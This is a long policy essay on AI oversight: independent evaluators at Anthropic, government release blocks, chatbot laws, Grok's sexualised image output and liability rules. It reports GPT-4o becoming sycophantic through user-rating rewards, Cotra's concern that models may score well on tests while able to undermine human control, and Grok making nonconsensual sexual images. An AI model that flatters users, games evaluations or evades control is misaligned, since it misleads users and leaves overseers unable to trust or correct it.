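An auditor that depends on a client's fees loses money if a harsh report drives the client away. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million in 2000 from the energy company Enron, whose accounts it audited, and more than half of that was for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen soon followed. The risk of ruin was not enough to keep Andersen strict. Partners who please a client collect the fees right away, while the whole firm suffers later if they are caught.

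The best evidence that better rules can change this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit, whatever the true figure. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

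Most of this could carry over to AI. Anthropic's June proposal would forbid financial ties between developers and their evaluators. It would also rate the evaluators and assign them to companies, to prevent what The Decoder calls "evaluator shopping". Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is for a chimney, where a second inspector can take the same reading, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model would deceive its users.

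An evaluator that takes no fees from a company can still have other ties to it. The non-profit METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, which it can afford because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic. That may be right, but few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of these people know one another, so a rule that strict could exclude most qualified evaluators.

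### The first embedded evaluators

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic has tried a closer form of evaluation by giving a METR team access like an employee's, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees got company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools.

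Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential information from what METR publishes. METR may then say that Anthropic removed information, and whether its findings depended significantly on it.

METR published the first results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

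METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, or 1.4 times with other developers' models included. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

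Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason, since a report on how to speed up AI research could make the race worse. But the redactions also force the public to rely on METR's reputation, because METR may publish any conclusion but little of the evidence for it.

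Even so, the access revealed uncertainty that Anthropic's own disclosures had not. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just under 2 and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than the company was.

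METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was an outsider with access when it disputed how Anthropic had applied its own threshold, whereas the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking its framework had to rely on public documents.

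METR still has no power to block a release. Gyges stresses that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after METR's report without needing its consent. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those supervisors work for an agency that can punish the bank. Outside access also creates another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information.

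### How the government stopped Claude Fable 5

The US government has already stopped a release without any testing law. News reports in June 2026 said that it had forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was formally only an export control on foreign nationals, but Anthropic could obey it only by suspending both models for everyone. Forlini's August report confirms that the government "effectively" took both models off the market and worked with Anthropic on their security before they returned.

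According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered even the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Stan (2026) reports in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company called the directive disproportionate. Anthropic also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups had tested Fable's filters for thousands of hours in total before the launch. Taking part in voluntary testing evidently doesn't guarantee that a developer can keep selling its model.

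Trump had issued his order ruling out mandatory licences only ten days earlier. The government can therefore block American developers' releases without a published standard or a set procedure. The power also has an odd gap, because a company that could reliably check its users' nationality could have kept selling to Americans. The episode also puts pressure on developers to accept the voluntary review, since one that declines must wonder what the government will do instead.

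### Who could stop a release, and on what proof

No American law yet requires a frontier model to pass a test before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but developers do not need its approval before release. The American measures and proposals differ most in who could act and what they would have to show.

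| | Who tests | Who could stop a release | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026, in force | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order | None set |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor, once a year | The audit is annual, not a test before each release | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Not CAISI, which could only evaluate | Not applicable |
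| Anthropic's June proposal | At least one independent evaluator | The government | A significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, if the government asks | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's principles, November | Government agencies or evaluators they license | The government | An unacceptable risk to the public |

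In June Anthropic publicly asked for a power to block releases that went beyond current law and the proposals then in Congress, but the bill it was privately circulating there, which Politico published on 16 October, would have made that power very hard to use. A model that gives a terrorist useful advice creates a serious danger, but a judge might well not call that danger imminent until somebody starts to build the weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

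Amodei's November essay returned to a broader power to block models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out its principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed evaluators would test the models, and every frontier company would have evaluators embedded in it. The law would limit how soon a new model may help build its successors and how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for decisions to block a model, so that they are neither arbitrary nor secret. The essay is an outline, and the burden of proof in an actual bill would matter more than any of the five principles.

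Illinois's audits are the only measure here that a legislature has made compulsory. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A yearly audit can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but developers release new models every few weeks, so it can't check each one before release.

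The Great American AI Act, the bipartisan draft in Congress, would override state laws for three years. If it passed in 2027 and courts treated the audits as regulation of development, Illinois could lose the first two rounds of audits. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

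### Objections to a power to block

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on the existing tests may only mean that the model learned to do well on them during training. A certificate based on such tests could make people more confident without making them safer.

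This is a good reason not to treat the four areas of risk alike. Tests of hacking are fairly concrete, because a model either breaks into the target system or it doesn't, so a regulator could make release depend on them now. For loss of control, the regulator could begin by requiring developers to publish their evidence, which Cotra thinks researchers need before they can develop standards. A test that misses many dangers can still change developers' behaviour, as the figure of one in five suggests, but only if it catches carelessness often enough and at random, because a developer that knows which faults a test misses can leave them unfixed.

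Approval may also favour large companies. Suppose a full evaluation costs $5 million. That is 1% of the revenue of a company at Anthropic's proposed threshold of $500 million, but only about 0.01% of OpenAI's $40 billion a year. The threshold exempts most start-ups, but not a small competitor that spends heavily on research and has just reached the frontier. The government could fund the tests through a levy proportional to revenue, which would remove most of this difference and stop developers from paying their own evaluators. Waiting for approval would still be hardest on a company with one product and little cash.

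A recent case supports the fear that officials would abuse the power to block a release. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. PPC Land reports that a federal court blocked the designation in March as retaliation against protected speech. An administration with a grudge against a company could do more damage by refusing to approve one of its models, particularly if the reasons were classified.

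Amodei's answer is to confine the power to the four risks, base decisions on an outside assessment and add protection against political favouritism. This is reasonable because officials hurt Anthropic twice in 2026 without any licensing law, and a statute requiring evidence and written reasons could give them less discretion than they have today. To achieve this, Congress would also have to limit the other tools available to them. Otherwise, officials who lost under the new procedure could go back to export controls.

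Testing before release also does not cover models that a developer uses only internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. The acceleration that METR measured comes from AI used within Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) extrapolates from it that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year. A law that covered only products would give developers a new reason to keep their most capable models unreleased and use them to build the next ones.

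Amodei would also let the government block internal training and use. Enforcing that is harder than stopping a sale, because training has no launch date and outsiders may not know the model exists. An inspector would need to already be inside the company, so embedded evaluators and a power to block would work better together than either does alone. So far, Anthropic hosts evaluators voluntarily, and the government has used its power to block without them.

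## Rules for chatbots and synthetic sexual images

Tests before release mostly check for abilities that could cause a catastrophe. A chatbot that flatters a troubled teenager or an image editor that makes fake nude images of a classmate could pass all of them. Both kinds of product reached millions of people before their makers added important safeguards, and most of the rules came even later.

### Why a chatbot may be too agreeable

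A company that earns more when people use its chatbot more has a reason to make the chatbot agreeable and hard to leave. It has this incentive even if it has no competitors. OpenAI takes in about $5 billion a quarter from consumers, so a change in how ChatGPT talks to users that raised this income by 1% would bring in another $50 million a quarter.

How strongly a company is motivated to prolong conversations depends on how it charges. Advertising brings in more money the longer people talk. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they talk, and heavy users cost more to serve, so a company that relies on subscriptions gains less from long conversations than from customers who would feel a loss if they cancelled.

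Customers usually avoid products that hurt them, but people like flattery even when it harms them. In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, participants rated flattering AI answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering system again. Those who had discussed a personal conflict with it also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. A company that measured only ratings and repeat use would have judged the flattering system a success.

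### How user ratings made GPT-4o flatter people

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

Late in training, OpenAI gives a model a prompt, scores its answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

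Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for user ratings, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. The candid answer wins by 7.6 to 5.4 if ratings make up a tenth of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6 if they make up half. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new user-rating signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

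OpenAI's checks before release had much the same weakness. The update did well on standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, as one would expect with a model that had learned to please them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

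OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, before any lawsuit or new law required it to. Market pressure can evidently make a company withdraw an update whose flattery is crude enough to embarrass it. OpenAI promised to test for the problem and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is better than relying on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but a person can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that keeps them away from other people.

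### SB 243 and other chatbot laws

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which Built In describes as giving human-like responses and able to meet a user's social needs. Chatbots for customer service or productivity are exempt. A California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT with Replika and Character.AI, which are marketed as companions. But according to OpenAI, many people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice".

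Under SB 243, an operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that operators must warn that companion chatbots may not suit minors.

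The California Legislature's *CA SB243* gives more protection to users the operator knows are minors. The operator must tell them that the chatbot is an AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation to take a break. The operator would not have to remind a teenager who talked for two hours and fifty minutes every day.

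These duties do little to change the incentive to keep people talking. An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, and to give everyone the three-hourly notice. The legislature removed the clause on engagement. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or put a child's approval ahead of the truth. He feared it would amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors.

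Duties that depend on knowing a user's age also give companies a reason not to find out. California's AB 1043, as passed in 2025, addresses this from January 2027 by requiring phones and app stores to give developers a user's age range, so that developers can't claim ignorance. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, avoids the problem by requiring reminders for users of every age, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Since August 2026, the European Union has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI unless this is already obvious.

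### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. The following month the Federal Trade Commission asked both companies and five others how they protect children who use their chatbots.

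| Change | What had already happened |
|---|---|
| October 2024: Character.AI announces stricter filters for minors and a notice after an hour of use | The Florida lawsuit, filed the same week |
| December 2024: Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | A second lawsuit, from families in Texas, three days earlier |
| April 2025: OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | Public complaints, but no lawsuit or inquiry over it |
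| September 2025: OpenAI launches parental controls | The California lawsuit and the federal inquiry |
| November 2025: Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Several lawsuits, the inquiry and the signing of SB 243 |
| January 2026: OpenAI begins estimating users' ages widely | All of these, with SB 243 now in force |

OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the lawsuit and before the federal inquiry. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours, and OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs of acute distress. Character.AI made the most drastic of these changes when it decided to end open-ended chat for minors, but they made up less than a tenth of its users.

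Most of the changes followed a lawsuit, but the threat of damages may not have caused them, because the deaths that led to the lawsuits also brought bad publicity and political attention. The changes show that both companies could add substantial safeguards within weeks or months, without a technical breakthrough, once they had a strong enough reason.

### Grok's image editor

Elon Musk's company xAI owns both the social network X and the chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

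Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They describe two estimates of how many were sexual:

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
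| Method | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; people checked a selection | A statistical model, extrapolated from the sample to all the images |
| Share that was sexual | At least 41%, counting only women | About 65%, counting men, women and children |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million, including 23,000 of children |

The center counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the center did not examine the original photographs or requests, or determine consent. Its total therefore includes an unknown number of harmless or consensual pictures. The figure for children rests on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, though even the low end would be a very serious failure.

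X benefited from the traffic, at least briefly. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, but none assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

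On 8 January, after several governments had begun to investigate, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying users. This sharply reduced the number of images, but it also made the feature a paid service. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X said it would block requests to Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. The block did not cover Grok's own app and website, which still let users make sexual images in private.

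The remaining safeguards let some sexualised images through for months. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that the magazine WIRED found such images on Grok's platform in June and that xAI removed them. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

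Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block the site. As of the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had made no finding on the images, though it had got X to fix a flaw in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images because Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover that (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). The European Commission's case was also still open in December.

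Countries that cut off access got a response sooner. Malaysia and other countries banned Grok, and OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) reports that some bans ended after safety measures were in place. A company loses users on the first day of a ban, while a fine may be years away. But a ban also cuts off everyone who was using the product harmlessly.

### Removing an image or stopping the tool

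The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required social networks and similar sites to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

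The removal duty helps people who find the image quickly. For the classmate in the faked picture, 48 hours is two school days, which is bad but much better than having the picture online all year. The duty gives the maker of the tool little reason to change it, though. If victims report one image in fifty and each request costs a platform $10 to handle, the average image costs the platform 20 cents. A platform that always meets the deadline pays no penalty, however many images its own chatbot makes. The duty also doesn't cover a picture that someone makes in an app and never posts.

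For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of the European Parliament's 720 members. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, although only eight had manipulated images online at the time. They object that the EU's existing rules act after the harm and rely on victims to search for the images. The EU sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas Britain now has a 48-hour deadline, as the United States does.

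Since 2 December 2026, the EU has instead banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the ban applies to a provider if such images are the system's purpose or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) adds that it covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures. A general image editor can therefore stay on the market if its maker adds good filters. A company that doesn't add them could face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, which gives it a reason to act before anyone complains.

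That threat should work on a company with assets and customers in Europe, but it is much weaker against an anonymous site run from elsewhere. On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "nudifier" sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which seemed to have gone offline, was subject to Estonian law. Shultz and colleagues propose putting duties on the app stores, payment firms and web hosts that such sites need. The Commission has taken a step in that direction by asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep these tools from spreading.

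Freely available models are another gap. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that in tests, seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman when plainly asked. Only 3% had any moderation. Hugging Face could require filters only on the tools it runs itself.

### Whether the rules have reduced harm

No published study shows that SB 243, the Take It Down Act or the EU's ban, which is only days old, has reduced harm. The sites in the December count drew more than six million visits from the EU in October. Repeating that count in a few months would give a first indication of the ban's effect.

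The fall in Grok's output after 8 January is the clearest measured change, but it followed a company decision made under pressure from several governments, so it can't be attributed to any single law. Outsiders also can't see private use of Grok's app. Public posts can be hard to study too, and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its research on such images (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*).

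Evidence on chatbots comes mainly from the companies that make them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share of today's 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million people a week. OpenAI also reported that an updated model fell short of the company's guidelines 65% to 80% less often across several mental health topics. This is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the guidelines, and better answers don't show how users fared afterwards.

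Operators' first annual reports under SB 243 are not due until July 2027 (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Operators must report how often their chatbots referred users to crisis services. If the number rises, users may be in greater distress, or the software may be better at detecting it. To learn whether the law helps, researchers would need to compare outcomes for similar users with and without its protections, but SB 243 doesn't require operators to supply such data.

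### Age checks, privacy and free expression

A company can protect minors only if it can tell which users are minors. It can ask for an identity document, scan a face or estimate age from behaviour, but each method collects information that a chatbot would not otherwise need. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to settle disputes about their age.

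Guessing users' ages is less intrusive than requiring proof, but it makes mistakes. Suppose 10% of a service's users are minors, and the software recognises 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people made to prove their age or accept limits would be adults. That may be acceptable if the limits are mild, such as earlier reminders and stricter filters on sexual content. It is harder to accept if a wrong guess locks an adult out of a confidential conversation. Operators can offer crisis referrals to everyone, since these need no age check.

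An alert to parents could save a teenager's life, but teenagers who expect an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some teenagers are in distress because of their parents.

Removal duties threaten lawful speech by giving platforms an incentive to remove too much. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform may owe more than $50,000 for wrongly keeping a picture up but faces no liability for wrongly removing one in good faith. Since a single post is worth almost nothing to the platform, it will remove the picture even if it thinks the request is probably false. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, warned that people would use such requests against lawful content. Unlike American copyright law, the act gives the person who posted a picture no formal way to contest its removal. Adding one, with penalties for knowingly false requests, would reduce the abuse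 without slowing removal.

Rules for tools restrict expression before anyone has seen the image. A filter usually cannot determine whether the person in a photograph consented, so it may block a swimwear designer or someone editing their own holiday pictures. These losses are fairly small compared with the harm to people in faked images, and the designer can use other software. Chatbot filters need more care, because blocking every mention of suicide could turn away someone who wants to talk about a friend's death.

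American courts will probably be more willing to uphold rules that protect identifiable people than broad limits on what a chatbot may discuss. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-made sexual images that only appeared to show children, partly because producing them harmed no real child. The challengers did not contest a separate ban on altered pictures of real children, and the court said such pictures are closer to the abuse that the law may forbid.

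## Liability for harm

Most of the safeguards that Character.AI and OpenAI built for teenagers came after a family sued. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that expecting to pay for harm also gives companies a reason to test and to build protections before release. In the worked example on competition, liability raises λ, the share of the harm that a firm pays for. The size of the increase depends on what victims must prove, how many of them sue and whether the firm has the money to pay.

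### How expected damages change a release

Suppose a new model will do $10 million of harm to other people unless its developer first spends $3 million on a safeguard. If the developer has only a 25% chance of having to pay for the harm, its expected liability is $2.5 million, so it saves $500,000 on average by releasing the model without the safeguard.

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the standard correction in 1998, which is to divide the harm by the chance that the firm will have to pay. Here, dividing $10 million by 0.25 gives damages of $40 million. The firm would then pay $10 million on average, so it will buy any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. Of the $40 million, $10 million compensates the victims, and the court adds the other $30 million as punitive damages.

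To apply this formula, a court needs to know the chance that a firm will have to pay, here 25%, but it sees only the cases that reach it. Larger awards also attract more lawsuits, which can raise that chance. If it rose to 50%, the right award would fall to $20 million, and a court that kept awarding $40 million would make firms expect to pay twice the cost of the harm they do.

### What a victim must prove

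American victims can sue under three main rules, which reward different kinds of care.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | What care it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Established precautions, but little beyond them |
| Product liability | The product had a defect, and the defect caused the harm | Safer designs and clearer warnings |
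| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous | Any precaution cheaper than the harm, including new research or a later release |

Courts consider only a narrow set of questions when they judge whether someone took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil draws a comparison with road accidents, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. An AI developer that ran all the usual tests would probably owe no damages if a criminal then got around its model's safeguards and used it to run a large scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

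Suppose a model would do $60 million of harm without precautions. Standard testing costs $5 million and cuts the harm to $30 million. New safety research costing another $10 million would cut it to $10 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer does the testing, owes nothing for the remaining $30 million and has no reason to pay for the research. Under strict liability, it would owe the $30 million, so it spends $10 million on research to save $20 million in damages. If releasing the model would then earn less than the remaining $10 million of harm, the developer would not release it.

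Product liability usually falls between negligence and strict liability. American lawyers call it strict, but in many states a victim who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. That is hard to show for an AI model when even its developer cannot explain its answers.

Courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so the owner pays for foreseeable injuries however careful he was. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he responds to three scholars who fear that this would hinder innovation. He argues that strict liability discourages a release only when the risks exceed the benefits, and that courts would find it easier to apply because they would not have to decide what counts as reasonable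 care in a highly technical field. But a developer does not collect all the benefits of its work, such as the value of a cure to patients, so paying for all the harm could still make it too cautious. Weil would use subsidies to correct for that. Developers may reasonably object that they would be more certain to pay the damages than to receive the subsidies.

Several companies may contribute to one injury. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil discusses a model that one company trains, a second adapts and a third sells. Some states let the victim collect full damages from any responsible company, which can then recover part of the money from the others. Elsewhere, each company pays only its own share. If a court assigns 70% of the responsibility for a $1 million injury to the developer and 30% to a bankrupt deployer, the victim gets $1 million under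 the first rule and $700,000 under the second. The first rule also gives developers a reason to find out who their customers are.

### The chatbot lawsuits

The two best-known cases about chatbots and suicide show how little the courts have settled so far.

| | Garcia v. Character Technologies | Raine v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | October 2024, in a federal court in Florida | August 2025, in a California state court |
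| The family alleges | The app lacked adequate protection for minors and drew a 14-year-old into a harmful dependence | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicidal thinking, and OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to launch before a Google product |
| The company answers | A chatbot's words are protected speech, and the app is not a product | ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help, and he got around its safeguards in breach of its terms |
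| Finding on who was responsible | None | None known |
| Outcome | Settled in January 2026, on undisclosed terms | No verdict known |

The Florida court made the most important ruling in May 2025, on a request by Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, to dismiss the case. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She let claims against Google go ahead because the family alleged that it had helped build the underlying technology. She dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted distress.

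At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a remedy. The ruling therefore did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death. Character Technologies and Google then settled this case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas, so no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. A settlement can cost a company a great deal, but other developers can only guess how much, and the evidence mostly stays private.

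The Raine family amended its complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm before their son died. The allegation could affect the size of an award, because California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. OpenAI denies that it caused the death and says he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened her son's delusions before he killed her and himself. If her estate won, developers would have a stronger reason to prevent harm to people other than their users.

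### New rules in Europe and bills in Congress

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for harm caused by defective software, including AI systems, even if no one proves they were careless. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product that its maker substantially changes after that date, for example through an update, counts as new.

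A victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. These presumptions suit generative AI because the developer holds most of the evidence.

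The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data, but only individuals can claim. The classmate in the faked picture might have a case if she suffered such harm and the image tool broke the EU's new ban. As a company, Hugging Face could not use the directive against OpenAI. The directive also lets a developer avoid paying compensation if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state removes that defence. Frontier developers will probably use this defence often, because their models sometimes fail in ways that nobody predicted.

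*Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*, an online tracker for lawyers, notes that technology contracts typically leave the risk with customers rather than suppliers. Under the directive, a company cannot use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue the systems' developers. Deployers would also be liable if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not make users sign away their rights, and states could keep stricter rules.

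Two later proposals respond to attacks by AI agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

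| Measure | When the developer would pay | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | A defect caused the damage | Covers products marketed after 9 December |
| AI LEAD Act | The design was defective, the warnings were inadequate, an express promise was false, or the product was unreasonably dangerous | Not passed |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | The developer failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills | Not passed |
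| CLAIM Act | Its agents caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | Draft |

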